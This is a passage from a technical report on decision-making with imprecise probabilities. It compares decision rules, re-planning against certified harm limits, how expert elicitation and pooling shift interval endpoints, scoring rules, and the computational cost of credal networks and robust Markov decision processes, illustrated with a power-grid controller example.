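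The overall rate of dynamic consistency, 66.2 per cent, is misleading because it includes 43 people who chose red for both parities, even though the hedge offered one more winning card. If those choices do not count as consistent, the rate falls to 38.9 per cent, close to the earlier result. The stakes were also low, since a mistake cost about 5 cents on average. Participants did not know they would choose again, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have committed to a plan or anticipated their own reversal.

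Dilation has less support. In the experiment in *Ambiguous information and dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2023), participants valued a $20 bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A computer then named the ball's colour, truthfully or falsely depending on a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition. If the message might be true with any probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of winning widens from 0.5 to that same range, and a bettor who values the bet at its lowest expected payoff would lower that value from $10 to $4.

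Shishkin and Ortoleva found no such drop. Among participants who were averse or neutral to ambiguity, the median change was zero, and most did not change their valuation at all. The ambiguity-averse participants also did not typically pay to avoid the message. Only ambiguity-seeking participants behaved roughly as predicted, valuing the bet substantially more after the message. The majority may have followed a plan-dependent update, or they may have ignored the message because its reliability was doubtful. It would also have been easier to ignore than the announcement in Rotterdam, which was true and removed half the cards. The experiments are therefore evidence that ambiguity-averse people reverse their plans, but not that they avoid information, which the same update rule also predicts.

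### Which other rules reverse their plans

Some other rules behave this way too. The table shows the results of applying other rules to the original urn with 90 balls, updating every distribution by Bayes' rule. The smooth rule uses λ = 3 and equal initial weights on $b = 1/6$ and $b = 1/2$, and it updates these weights as well. The figures for minimax regret are largest regrets, so lower is better.

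| Rule | Black or yellow / red or yellow, beforehand | Black / red, given "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Hurwicz, α = 0.7 | 0.667 / 0.600 | 0.413 / 0.480 |
| Smooth (sure equivalent) | 0.667 / 0.627 | 0.474 / 0.477 |
| Minimax regret | 0.167 / 0.167 | 0.333 / 0.200 |
| Multiplier, equal chances as best guess | tie | tie |

The Hurwicz rule reverses here at any α above 0.5. Below 0.5 it is consistent on this pair of bets, but when yellow pays nothing it prefers black beforehand and red afterwards. A rectangular set doesn't solve the problem in general, because the backward calculation works for the lower and upper expectations separately but not for their average. Minimax regret goes from a tie to a clear preference for red, and if black pays 5 per cent more, it reverses. For bets like these, the multiplier rule behaves as if it had one distribution, so it avoids reversals but also shows no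 preference for known odds.

Other rules can be consistent under special conditions. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, characterise when the smooth rule can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, using a condition that resembles rectangularity. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that if an agent values plans by working backwards and satisfies a standard monotonicity condition, its aversion to ambiguity cannot change when every payoff rises by the same sure amount. The smooth rule meets this requirement with an exponential function, but not with many other concave functions.

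E-admissibility and maximality never force an agent to abandon a permitted plan when evidence arrives. Under E-admissibility, a permitted plan is best under some distribution, so its continuation is best under the updated version of that distribution. Under maximality, if an alternative continuation were better under every updated distribution, substituting it would have improved the plan under every original distribution, so the plan would not have been permitted. Interval dominance can force an agent to abandon a permitted plan, because two plans can have overlapping ranges of expected utility while their continuations do not.

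After either message about the coins, E-admissibility and maximality allow the agent to decline the bet on heads, because the bet's expected value can be anywhere from −40 to 60. But declining after both messages is worse by 10 under every distribution than accepting after both. Under E-admissibility, declining after a match requires $q$ to be at most 0.4, and declining after a mismatch requires it to be at least 0.6, so an agent that uses one distribution throughout cannot decline in both cases. Because of dilation, new evidence can also leave the controller with more permitted acts than it had before.

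### Whether a certificate survives re-planning

A proof that a policy meets the harm limit applies only to that policy. If the controller later follows a different continuation, the proof no longer applies to the controller's behavior, even if the change makes the line safer, as it does on the insured grid.

A single revision is easy to check. Suppose that after each possible observation, the revised continuation keeps the probability of harm at or below $\delta$ under every updated distribution. Then for every original distribution,

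$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_o P(o)\, P(\text{harm} \mid o) \le \delta,$$

provided no harm was possible before the observation. The revised policy therefore meets the original limit.

Repeated revisions can also push the probability of harm over the limit, even if every plan has a valid certificate when the controller adopts it. Suppose the limit is 0.015 for a week and the surge probability may be 0.5 every evening, independently. The plan "Full load tonight, Shutdown for the next six evenings" passes the same test because its probability of harm is at most 0.01. The next day, the controller drops the rest of the plan and adopts a new one that starts with Full load and passes for the same reason. After seven evenings at full load, the probability that harm has occurred can reach $1 - 0.99^7$, or about 6.8 per cent.

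The verifier can prevent this by certifying the re-planning procedure as a whole, since the procedure is itself a policy. It can also carry the risk forward, much as the infra-Bayesian offset carries value. After a history $h$, it would require, for every distribution in the original set,

$$P(\text{harm outside } h) + P(h)\,P(\text{harm} \mid h) \le \delta,$$

where the first term covers all the other histories, including those in which harm has already occurred.

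The first term assumes that the controller would have followed its certified plan on those other histories. If it can also revise the plan there, it can use the same allowance twice. Suppose the certified policy is Shutdown whatever the sensor shows, and the limit is 0.008. Switching to Full load adds at most 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.008 after an alarm and at most 0.002 after no alarm, so each switch passes when checked separately. But a controller that would make both switches runs at full load whatever the sensor shows, and its probability of harm can reach 0.01, which exceeds the limit. The verifier must therefore divide the allowance among the branches in advance or check all the revisions together.

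Even when the total risk is calculated correctly, a policy within the limit can include an action that exceeds the limit at the time it is taken, as Full load did after an alarm in the first sensor example. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs a limit on each action as well as on the whole policy, and has to include the run-time refusals in the policy that the verifier certifies.

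## How errors in eliciting the set change the choice

The comparisons so far have assumed an interval from 0.1 to 0.5. An engineer has to obtain those endpoints from experts or data, and the method used can change them as much as the evidence does.

### Building an interval

Experts often dislike giving exact probabilities but will make comparisons with confidence. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (2013) proposes turning whatever an expert will say into constraints on the distribution. Suppose an expert says that a surge is less likely than not, but at least as likely as a line fault. If line faults happen on 10 per cent of evenings, the probability of a surge is between 0.1 and 0.5. More questions may narrow this interval or reveal that the expert's statements contradict each other.

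*Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), on a medical expert system, converts an expert's imprecise assessment into an imaginary sample that real data can outweigh. For example, an engineer might treat an expert's range of 0.1 to 0.5 as two standard deviations either side of 0.3. The expert's opinion then counts for as much as a record of 6 surges in 20 evenings. If there are 4 surges in the next 80 evenings, the combined record is 10 in 100 and the estimate falls to 0.1. The new data reduce the effect of the expert's error, but the engineer has put a probability distribution over $p$, as the smooth rule requires.

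With data alone, the engineer can keep every value of $p$ that explains the record nearly as well as the best-fitting value $\hat p$. After $k$ surges in $n$ evenings, $p$ stays in the set if

$$\left(\frac{p}{\hat p}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}\right)^{n-k} \ge c,$$

where $c$ is a cut-off between 0 and 1. This is the same as capping the relative entropy of $\hat p$ with respect to $p$ at $\ln(1/c)/n$, so the set shrinks as data accumulate. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* applies the method to neural networks by counting training examples according to their similarity to the new case. A case unlike anything in the training data therefore gets a wide set.

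The imprecise Dirichlet model instead adds $s$ imaginary evenings to the record and allows any number of them to have had a surge, which gives an interval from $k/(n+s)$ to $(k+s)/(n+s)$. An engineer can also choose a robustness radius around the estimate, either by allowing a fixed error in each direction or by mixing in a limited share of any other distribution. The table applies these methods to a record of 3 surges in 10 evenings.

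| Method | Interval for $p$ | Worst-case rule | Hurwicz, α = 0.6 | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood cut-off 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.48 | Shutdown | Full load | Full load |
| Likelihood cut-off 0.1 | 0.07 to 0.63 | Shutdown | Shutdown | Full load |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, $s = 1$ | 0.27 to 0.36 | Full load | Full load | Full load |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, $s = 2$ | 0.25 to 0.42 | Shutdown | Full load | Full load |
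| 0.3 plus or minus 0.12 | 0.18 to 0.42 | Shutdown | Full load | Full load |
| 0.3 with 12% of any other distribution | 0.26 to 0.38 | Full load | Full load | Full load |

The data from the ten evenings do not determine $c$, $s$ or the radius. In large samples, cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.1 correspond to confidence levels of about 76 and 97 per cent, but someone still has to choose the level. More data reduce the problem. With 30 surges in 100 evenings, a cut-off of 0.5 gives an interval from 0.25 to 0.36, and all three rules select Full load.

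### How many experts to ask

The most cautious way to pool experts is to keep every value that any of them considers possible, so the interval can only grow as the engineer asks more people. Suppose each expert gives a single estimate, and these estimates are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5. The worst-case rule selects Shutdown if at least one estimate is above 0.4. The chance of this is 44 per cent with two experts, 76 per cent with five and 94 per cent with ten, even though the later experts are no more pessimistic on average than the first.

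The Hurwicz rule with α = 0.6 behaves differently because extra experts also lower the bottom of the interval. With enough experts, the interval approaches 0.1 to 0.5 and the rule selects Full load.

Keeping only the values that all the experts accept has the opposite fault, since the interval shrinks with each additional expert and may become empty. Averaging the endpoints avoids both trends but gives little influence to a lone expert who has spotted a real danger. An engineer who pools by the widest range should therefore fix the number of experts before hearing any answers, and record it with the interval.

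### Question format and rounding

In most surveys, respondents give one percentage, which hides any range they have in mind. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) analysed the answers of 1,255 older Americans about their chance of developing dementia. The interviewers asked for a number, then whether it was exact, and let those who had rounded give a range.

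Only 34.8 per cent of respondents said their first number was exact, while 14.3 per cent had rounded a precise figure and 46.5 per cent gave a range. The median range was 20 points wide, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide. More educated respondents were more likely to give a range, so giving one was not a sign of failing to understand the question. A sizeable share of the ranges did not contain the respondent's own first answer, so an engineer cannot recover the range by drawing a band around a single number.

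*Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, the three economists' earlier paper on the same survey, reports that answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, where most of the grid's switching points are. An expert whose upper figure is 0.27 may round it to 0.25. Full load then appears to meet the 0.005 harm limit, although its worst-case probability of harm is 0.0054.

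Errors in small probabilities can matter even more. Giustinelli and colleagues found that people's first answers overstated very small probabilities compared with their answers after follow-up questions. In the grid example, Full load causes harm in 2 per cent of surges. If the expert says 5 per cent, the worst-case probability of harm rises from 0.01 to 0.025, and the verifier rejects a setting that meets the 0.015 limit. If the expert says 2 per cent but the true figure is 3, the true worst-case probability is 0.015, which leaves no safety margin. This one-point error changes the worst-case probability as much as moving the upper endpoint of $p$ from 0.5 to 0.75.

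### How the question divides the outcomes

People who judge the chances of several outcomes tend to start from equal probabilities and adjust too little, so their answers depend on how the question divides the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, demonstrated this in five studies. In one, business students judged which school would come first in a magazine's next ranking. The median probability for Wharton was 30 per cent when the form had six categories and 60 per cent when it had two, although both forms mentioned the same schools. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

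A simple model shows what this could do to the grid. Suppose an expert's belief about the upper endpoint is $b = 0.35$, but the answer gives a weight of 0.3 to equal probabilities:

$$\text{answer} = 0.7\,b + 0.3 \times \frac{\text{number of categories that are surges}}{\text{number of categories}}.$$

| Categories on the form | Answer | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|
| Surge; minor fluctuation; no disturbance | 0.345 | Full load |
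| Surge; no surge | 0.395 | Full load |
| Storm surge; equipment surge; demand surge; no surge | 0.47 | Shutdown |

A more detailed form looks more careful, but here it changes the decision without adding any evidence.

The effect seems to be real but to vary between questions. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four earlier studies with 603 Americans. The median estimate of a job applicant's chance of success was 70 per cent when the wording suggested two outcomes and 50 per cent when it suggested ten. The difference was smaller for a question about next week's weather, and there was no reliable difference for one about share prices. The wording had no detectable effect on choices between two payments, with 21.0 per cent choosing the riskier option under one wording and 23.8 per cent under the other. But Ding and Feldman did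 not pay participants according to their choices, whereas the original experimenters did so for some of theirs.

Betting for money does not remove the bias either. The Journalist's Resource describes an experimental market on the weather in Münster. On average, a contract on 20 to 23.9°C sold for 0.354 and a contract on higher temperatures sold for 0.496, for a total of 0.85. A single contract covering both ranges sold for 0.707.

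Asking for a range lets an ignorant expert give a wide one, but two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on the suggested categories. Some participants widened their ranges when those categories conflicted with the correct ones, though an engineer cannot count on experts to do this.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* develops a correction from a model like the one above. If the engineer asks about each event separately, every answer contains the same contribution from equal probabilities. Subtracting the answer for "equipment surge" from the answer for "storm or equipment surge" cancels that contribution and leaves a figure proportional to the expert's belief in a storm surge. The engineer can rescale these figures to add up to 1. The accuracy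 of the correction depends on how well the model fits the expert.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reported in 1982 that ranges people intend to contain the truth 90 per cent of the time often contain it half the time or less. This overconfidence is partly due to the question format. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) note in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that asking people to produce a range leads to extreme overconfidence, while probability judgements can be fairly realistic in other formats.

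Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, attribute the difference to how people use the few cases they remember. People describe those cases accurately but assume the wider population looks the same. This does little harm when they judge how often a quantity falls within a given range, because the share in a small random sample is right on average. It does more harm when they produce the range themselves, because a small sample usually misses the extremes. The span from the lowest to the highest of $n$ independent cases contains the next one with probability $(n-1)/(n+1)$. This probability is only 60 per cent for four remembered cases, and reaching 90 per cent takes 19 cases.

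Suppose an expert gives a 90 per cent range of 0.25 to 0.35, but only half of the expert's past ranges contained the truth. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range should be about 2.4 times as wide, or 0.18 to 0.42. The worst-case rule then selects Shutdown instead of Full load.

Asking people to draw a histogram may reduce the need for such corrections. In an experiment in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, participants saw 100 numbers in quick succession and then predicted a new sample from the same source. Those who drew a histogram of the new sample were more accurate than those who answered direct questions about its percentiles.

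### Where each rule switches

In this example, the lower endpoint stays at 0.1 and the upper endpoint $u$ varies. All the rules select Full load at low values of $u$, and the table shows when that changes. The smooth rule here weights the two endpoints equally and uses λ = 0.05.

| Rule or test | Value of $u$ at the change | Result above it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm limit of 0.005 | 0.25 | Full load fails |
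| Worst-case rule | 0.40 | Shutdown |
| E-admissibility | 0.40 | Full load and Shutdown both permitted |
| Maximality | 0.40, then 0.44 | Shutdown joins the shortlist, then Reduced load |
| Smooth rule | 0.515 | Shutdown |
| Hurwicz rule, α = 0.6 | 0.60 | Shutdown |
| Minimax regret | 0.67 | Reduced load |
| Harm limit of 0.015 | 0.75 | Full load fails |

Above 0.75, the choice under minimax regret changes again, to Shutdown. With Full load no longer an option, the largest regret is at least 10 for Reduced load and 3 for Shutdown.

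The worst-case rule switches if $u$ falls to about 0.4 and the Hurwicz rule if it rises to about 0.6, so an error of 0.1 in the original endpoint of 0.5 is enough to change either choice. Overconfident experts tend to set $u$ too low. If the true upper endpoint is 0.65, the correct interval would have changed the Hurwicz controller's choice but not the worst-case controller's. If the number of experts or the form's categories have pushed $u$ up from 0.38, the worst-case controller has shut the line down only because of how the set was elicited, while the Hurwicz controller's choice is unaffected.

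With $u$ fixed at 0.5, raising the lower endpoint above 0.25 makes the Hurwicz rule switch to Shutdown, and raising it above 0.30 makes minimax regret switch too. The lower endpoint does not affect the worst-case rule or the harm test, because all three settings have their lowest expected payoff and highest probability of harm at the top of the interval.

The variational rule is sensitive to the centre of its penalty instead of the upper endpoint of the set. With the penalty $300(p-0.3)^2$, it selects Full load wherever the upper endpoint is, but it selects Shutdown if the engineer moves the centre from 0.30 to 0.32. The rule therefore helps an engineer who is more confident about the most plausible value than about the endpoints, but not one who is equally unsure of both.

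Near a switching point, a small error changes the guarantee only slightly but may change the payoff a lot. If $u$ is really 0.45 and the engineer records 0.39, the worst-case controller runs at full load with a true guarantee of 55, when it could have had 60. If $u$ is really 0.39 and the engineer records 0.45, the controller loses only 1 unit of guaranteed payoff, but it loses 30 units of expected payoff if $p$ is 0.1.

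### Two experts or a whole interval

Suppose the interval comes from two experts, one who says 0.1 and one who says 0.5. The engineer can keep only these two values or include every value between them, such as 0.4, which neither expert considers right.

Most of the rules, and the harm test, give the same result either way, because for a single evening the extremes they depend on fall at the two experts' values. E-admissibility can give a different result, because an act can be best at a value between the two experts' values without being best at either of them.

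A new setting called Battery meets the harm limit and pays 44 after a surge and 75 otherwise. Its expected payoff is $75 - 31p$, which is 71.9 at $p = 0.1$ and 59.5 at $p = 0.5$. Full load is better at the first value and Shutdown is better at the second, so Battery is not E-admissible if the set contains only these two points. It is E-admissible if the set is the whole interval between them, because it is the best act for $p$ between about 0.36 and 0.48. At $p = 0.4$, for example, Battery is worth 62.6, while Full load and Shutdown are each worth 60.

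Filling in the values between the two ends does not by itself change the other rules' results. The worst-case rule selects Shutdown, because Battery's lowest expectation is 59.5. The Hurwicz rule with α = 0.6 gives Battery 64.5 and Full load 66. Battery's largest regret is 18.1, compared with 10 for Full load. Maximality permits Battery on both sets. The smooth rule's choice can change, but only because the engineer has to spread its weights over the new values. With λ = 0.05, it selects Battery if the weight is split equally between the two ends and Full load if the weight is spread evenly across the interval.

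Filling in the values between the two experts' estimates affects more decision rules when one unknown $p$ governs several evenings. The chance of exactly one surge in three evenings is $3p(1-p)^2$, which is 0.24 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.375 at $p = 0.5$, but 0.44 at $p = 1/3$. If a contract penalises the operator in exactly that case, the worst case is inside the interval, at $p = 1/3$. No weighted average of the experts' forecasts for all three evenings gives a chance above 0.375, so averaging the forecasts misses this case. The engineer therefore has to state whether the set includes every value of $p$ in the interval or only averages of the two forecasts.

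### Incentives to move an endpoint

People with a stake in the decision may supply the endpoints. An operator who earns more when the line runs has a reason to report 0.39 instead of 0.5 to a worst-case controller. The neighbouring grid, which sells power during shutdowns, has a reason to report 0.41 even if it believes the figure is 0.3. To cause a shutdown, the neighbour would need to report above 0.60 to a Hurwicz controller at α = 0.6, and above 0.75 to a regret controller.

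The pooling method determines how much one expert can influence the choice. Suppose four experts give an upper endpoint of 0.3. If the engineer keeps the widest range, a fifth expert can trigger a shutdown by saying 0.41. If the engineer averages the endpoints, the fifth has to say more than 0.8. If the engineer takes the median, no answer from the fifth is enough. However, the widest range protects better against an expert who wants a dangerous act to pass the harm test, because an understated endpoint has no effect as long as another expert gives a higher one. This is a reason to use the widest range for the harm test and to consider a method that one expert can influence less for ranking payoffs.

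Filling in a set raises another strategic problem for regulators. Suppose an AI provider must score above 65 on each of two tests. One of its models scores 90 and 50, and another scores 50 and 90, so both fail. If the provider picks one of the two at random for each query, it averages 70 on each test and passes. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* proves that a regulator can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. A checklist of several tests usually violates this condition. The regulator can fill in the set so that mixtures of failing models also fail, but that also fails an honest provider whose single model scores 70 on both tests.

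### Scoring the experts

A scoring rule can reward an honest probability. Let $y$ be 1 if a surge occurs and 0 otherwise, and suppose an expert who reports $x$ pays a penalty of $(x-y)^2$. If the expert believes $p$, the expected penalty is

$$(x-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $x = p$. The incentive is weak for small lies, however. An expert who believes 0.5 and reports 0.4 adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty. If the shift in the controller's choice is worth 10 to that expert, the engineer has to multiply the penalty by at least 1,000 to make honesty pay.

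Experts who hold a range of probabilities are harder to score. An expert who holds the interval 0.1 to 0.5 and minimises the worst-case expected penalty will report 0.5, and so will one who holds 0.45 to 0.6. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* gives the general result that, for this penalty and the logarithmic one, a worst-case forecaster reports the distribution in the set with the greatest entropy. For two outcomes, that is the distribution closest to 50–50. The engineer can therefore infer little about an expert's range from the single number reported. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) extends scoring rules to forecasts that are themselves credal sets. Such a score must account for every distribution in the forecast, and the engineer must decide how to combine them, which is the same problem as choosing a decision rule.

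The engineer can also test experts on questions whose answers are known. In one established method, experts give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of several quantities, and the engineer checks how often the true value falls in each of the four intervals these define. If an expert's 90 per cent ranges contain the truth in only 5 of 10 cases, the engineer has good reason to widen them, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 such tests. The engineer also scores how informative the answers are, since an expert could otherwise hide ignorance by giving very wide ranges.

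### Reporting the switching point

The engineer can report the value at which the decision changes instead of defending a single endpoint. If that value is 0.40, an expert who cannot choose between 0.5 and 0.55 for the upper endpoint may still be sure that it is above 0.40, which is enough to apply the worst-case rule. If the experts disagree about which side of 0.40 the endpoint lies on, the operator learns that the choice depends on that disagreement. But if the engineer announces the value, interested parties will know exactly how far to exaggerate. To guard against this, the engineer can ask about several values and keep the payoffs confidential until the experts have answered.

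Nested sets allow the same check with data. After 3 surges in 10 evenings, the worst-case rule selects Full load only if the likelihood cut-off is above 0.81, which means discarding values of $p$ that fit the record almost as well as the best one. After 30 surges in 100 evenings, any cut-off above about 0.12 is enough. The longer record therefore gives much more support to running the line, although the observed frequency is the same. Sets ranked by confidence allow a similar report when the intervals come from experts.

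People also have to agree on the harm limit $\delta$. Full load passes if $u$ is at most $\delta/0.02$, so each change of 0.001 in the limit moves the largest acceptable $u$ by 0.05. In her revised thesis for ARIA, Ammann expects trust in verified systems to rest increasingly on specifications and their assumptions. She wants AI tools that help people state assumptions they hold only partly or tacitly and uncover hidden ones, as well as methods for combining different views of acceptable risk. These are still goals of the programme. A tool that writes the questions could also introduce the artefacts described above, so an auditor would need to ask the same question with different categories and check whether the answers cross a switching point.

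## What each rule costs to compute and to certify

The grid controller has three settings and one unknown probability, so an engineer can work out its choice under every rule by hand. In problems with many outcomes, acts and stages, the work depends heavily on the rule. It also depends on the task, because the controller has to find an act, while a verifier only has to confirm that the act meets the harm limit.

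### One decision with finitely many outcomes

Suppose there are $m$ possible outcomes and the evidence supplies $r$ linear constraints on their probabilities, such as "the chance of a surge is at most 0.5". These constraints define the credal set $\mathcal{P}$. A linear program finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, and standard software solves large ones quickly. If $X_a(j)$ is the payoff of act $a$ in outcome $j$ and $P_j$ is the probability of that outcome, the rules need these programs:

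- Worst-case rule: for each act, minimise $\sum_j P_j X_a(j)$ over $\mathcal{P}$.
- Hurwicz rule: for each act, find both the minimum and the maximum of the same sum.
- Maximality: for each ordered pair of acts, minimise $\sum_j P_j\,(X_b(j) - X_a(j))$, and remove $a$ if the result is above zero.
- E-admissibility: for each act $a$, look for one $P$ in $\mathcal{P}$ with $\sum_j P_j\,(X_a(j) - X_b(j)) \ge 0$ for every other act $b$, and keep $a$ if there is one.

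To apply minimax regret, the controller maximises the same differences between acts that it minimises to apply maximality. The maximum for a pair of acts in one order is the negative of the minimum in the reverse order, so the controller can use the same programs for both rules. The table extends Troffaes's counts for the rules that permit several acts.

| Rule | Programs for $n$ acts | 3 acts | 100 acts |
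|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | $n$ | 3 | 100 |
| Hurwicz | $2n$ | 6 | 200 |
| Interval dominance | $2n$ | 6 | 200 |
| E-admissibility | $n$, each with a constraint for every rival | 3 | 100 |
| Maximality | $n^2 - n$ | 6 | 9,900 |
| Minimax regret | $n^2 - n$ | 6 | 9,900 |

E-admissibility needs far fewer programs than maximality, although it looks harder because it refers to every distribution in the set. Troffaes suggests applying interval dominance before testing for maximality, since it never removes a maximal act. If 20 of 100 acts remain, the first step takes 200 programs and the second takes 380, for a total of 580 instead of 9,900.

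The smooth rule requires only an average for each act under each weighted distribution, and the multiplier rule evaluates each act with a formula. The variational rule requires one optimisation per act, which is nonlinear if the penalty is curved.

Randomizing changes these counts. Utkin and Augustin show that a single linear program finds the best mixture of acts under the worst-case rule. The best mixture is harder to find under the Hurwicz rule, because the upper expectation it uses is a convex function of the mixture and can have several local maxima. In Utkin and Augustin's three-state example, finding the best mixture took four programs, one for each corner of the credal set. A method that doesn't use the corners took 21 programs, plus more to check the answers. Avoiding the corners can still be worthwhile, because a credal set over $m$ outcomes can have as many as $m!$ corners, or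 3,628,800 for ten outcomes.

### A program and its proof

For Full load on the grid, the worst-case program minimises $0 \times p + 100(1-p)$ subject to $0.1 \le p \le 0.5$. The minimum is 50, at $p = 0.5$.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose solution proves that the answer to the first is correct. Suppose the constraints have the form $E_P[f_i] \ge b_i$. The dual for a lower expectation is

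$$\max\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \lambda_i b_i \;:\; c + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i \le X \text{ in every outcome},\ \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\}.$$

Let $S$ be 1 if there is a surge and 0 otherwise. Full load's payoff is at least $100 - 100S$ whether or not there is a surge, and the chance of a surge is at most 0.5, so its expected payoff is at least 50. Anyone can check this argument without solving an optimization program. Multipliers that are not optimal still give a valid but weaker guarantee. For example, Full load's payoff is also at least $90 - 90S$, so its expected payoff is at least 45.

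The same method gives upper bounds on harm. Under full load, the chance of harm is at most $0.02S$ in both outcomes. Since the chance of a surge is at most 0.5, this proves the earlier bound of 0.01. Using 0.03 in place of 0.02 would give a bound of 0.015, which is still low enough for the looser limit.

### Why larger models are harder

A linear program has one variable for each outcome, so 30 yes-or-no facts about weather, demand and equipment would give it about a billion variables. Modellers usually avoid listing every combination by using a Bayesian network, which gives each fact a small table of probabilities that depend only on a few other facts. A credal network replaces the probabilities in these tables with credal sets.

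This makes the model compact, but the probability of an event becomes a sum of products of unknown numbers, so finding its minimum and maximum is no longer a linear program. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) shows that this problem is NP-hard even when at most one path connects any two variables and each table has its own separate constraints. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

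For general networks, *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) places the problem in a harder class, $NP^{PP}$. Roughly, a solver has to search over the unknown tables, and checking each candidate is as hard as inference in an ordinary Bayesian network. Ordinary inference becomes easy when the network is close to a tree, but credal inference can remain hard on such networks, according to *CREPO* (2021), a collection of test problems for credal networks.

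An algorithm can find exact bounds in polynomial time if all variables have two values, at most one path connects any two of them, and each table has separate constraints. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013) proved in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* that with three values per variable, the problem is NP-hard even on trees. That result assumes strong independence, which requires independence within each distribution at the corners of the set. They also consider a weaker assumption, epistemic irrelevance, which only requires that learning one variable's value leave the range of probabilities for another unchanged. Under this assumption, inference on trees takes polynomial time.

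In *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) compute exact bounds by brute force. The expected score is linear in each unknown probability when the others are fixed, so it reaches its minimum and maximum when every unknown is at one end of its range. Their software tries all $2^k$ combinations of endpoints for $k$ unknowns, which is 16 for four and more than a million for 20. They point out that computing exact bounds is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. A polynomial-time method that works for every model is therefore unlikely, but a model with few unknowns may be easy.

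Faster methods were also tested on an urn with one colour of known probability and up to 14 others in unknown proportions. Gradient descent, which improves a guess step by step, was accurate up to nine colours. Using it to certify a limit on harm is risky because a search that stops too early underestimates the worst case. The search can prove an act unsafe by finding one distribution in the set under which the act is too harmful, but failing to find one does not prove the act safe.

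### Robust planning over many steps

A Markov decision process is a standard model of repeated choice. In each state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a new state with known probabilities. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count less. A robust Markov decision process replaces the known probabilities with a set of possible distributions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case total discounted reward over that set.

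If the set is rectangular, so that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the rest, the agent can plan backwards. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, gives the recursion:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \Big\}.$$

Repeatedly applying this formula to any initial guess leads to the optimal values. With linear constraints, each inner minimum is a small linear program. An optimal policy then needs only one action per state, without memory or randomization.

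The same backward calculation bounds harm. Suppose a relay adjusts to the first evening's conditions and causes harm with probability 0.02 if the second evening differs, that is, if exactly one of the two evenings has a surge. The surge probability is between 0.1 and 0.5 each evening and may change in between. After a first-evening surge, the worst chance of harm is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, at $p = 0.1$. After a quiet first evening, it is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, at $p = 0.5$. Before the first evening, the worst chance is therefore

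$$\max_{0.1 \le p \le 0.5} \{0.018\,p + 0.01(1-p)\} = 0.014.$$

For rectangular sets with linear constraints, Pérez proves that checking whether a given policy of this simple kind reaches a target takes polynomial time. Finding such a policy is at least as hard as solving parity games, a type of two-player game on a graph, and the fastest algorithm Pérez cites for solving them takes somewhat longer than polynomial time. The difficulty comes from discount factors very close to 1. At any fixed discount factor, robust policy iteration finds the best policy in polynomial time by repeatedly evaluating the current policy and switching to better actions where there are any.

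The amount of computation also depends on the shape of the set. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) covers sets that limit how far any single transition probability can move from an estimate. It proves that, for these sets and a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic steps policy iteration needs depends only on the size of the problem, not on the number of digits in its probabilities. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) extends this result to sets that limit the total change in the probabilities, and finds that some other distance measures make even a fixed policy hard to evaluate.

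### Planning without rectangular sets

If the same unknown affects several states, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves this using the problem of deciding whether a closed route can visit every point of a network exactly once. In the proof, the agent has no choices and earns a reward only at its starting point. The set contains all transition probabilities that use only the network's links and make the total probability of entering each point equal 1. The worst case delays the agent's return as long as possible, and the total reward then reaches a certain minimum exactly when such a route exists. A fast way to compute the worst case would therefore also solve the route problem quickly.

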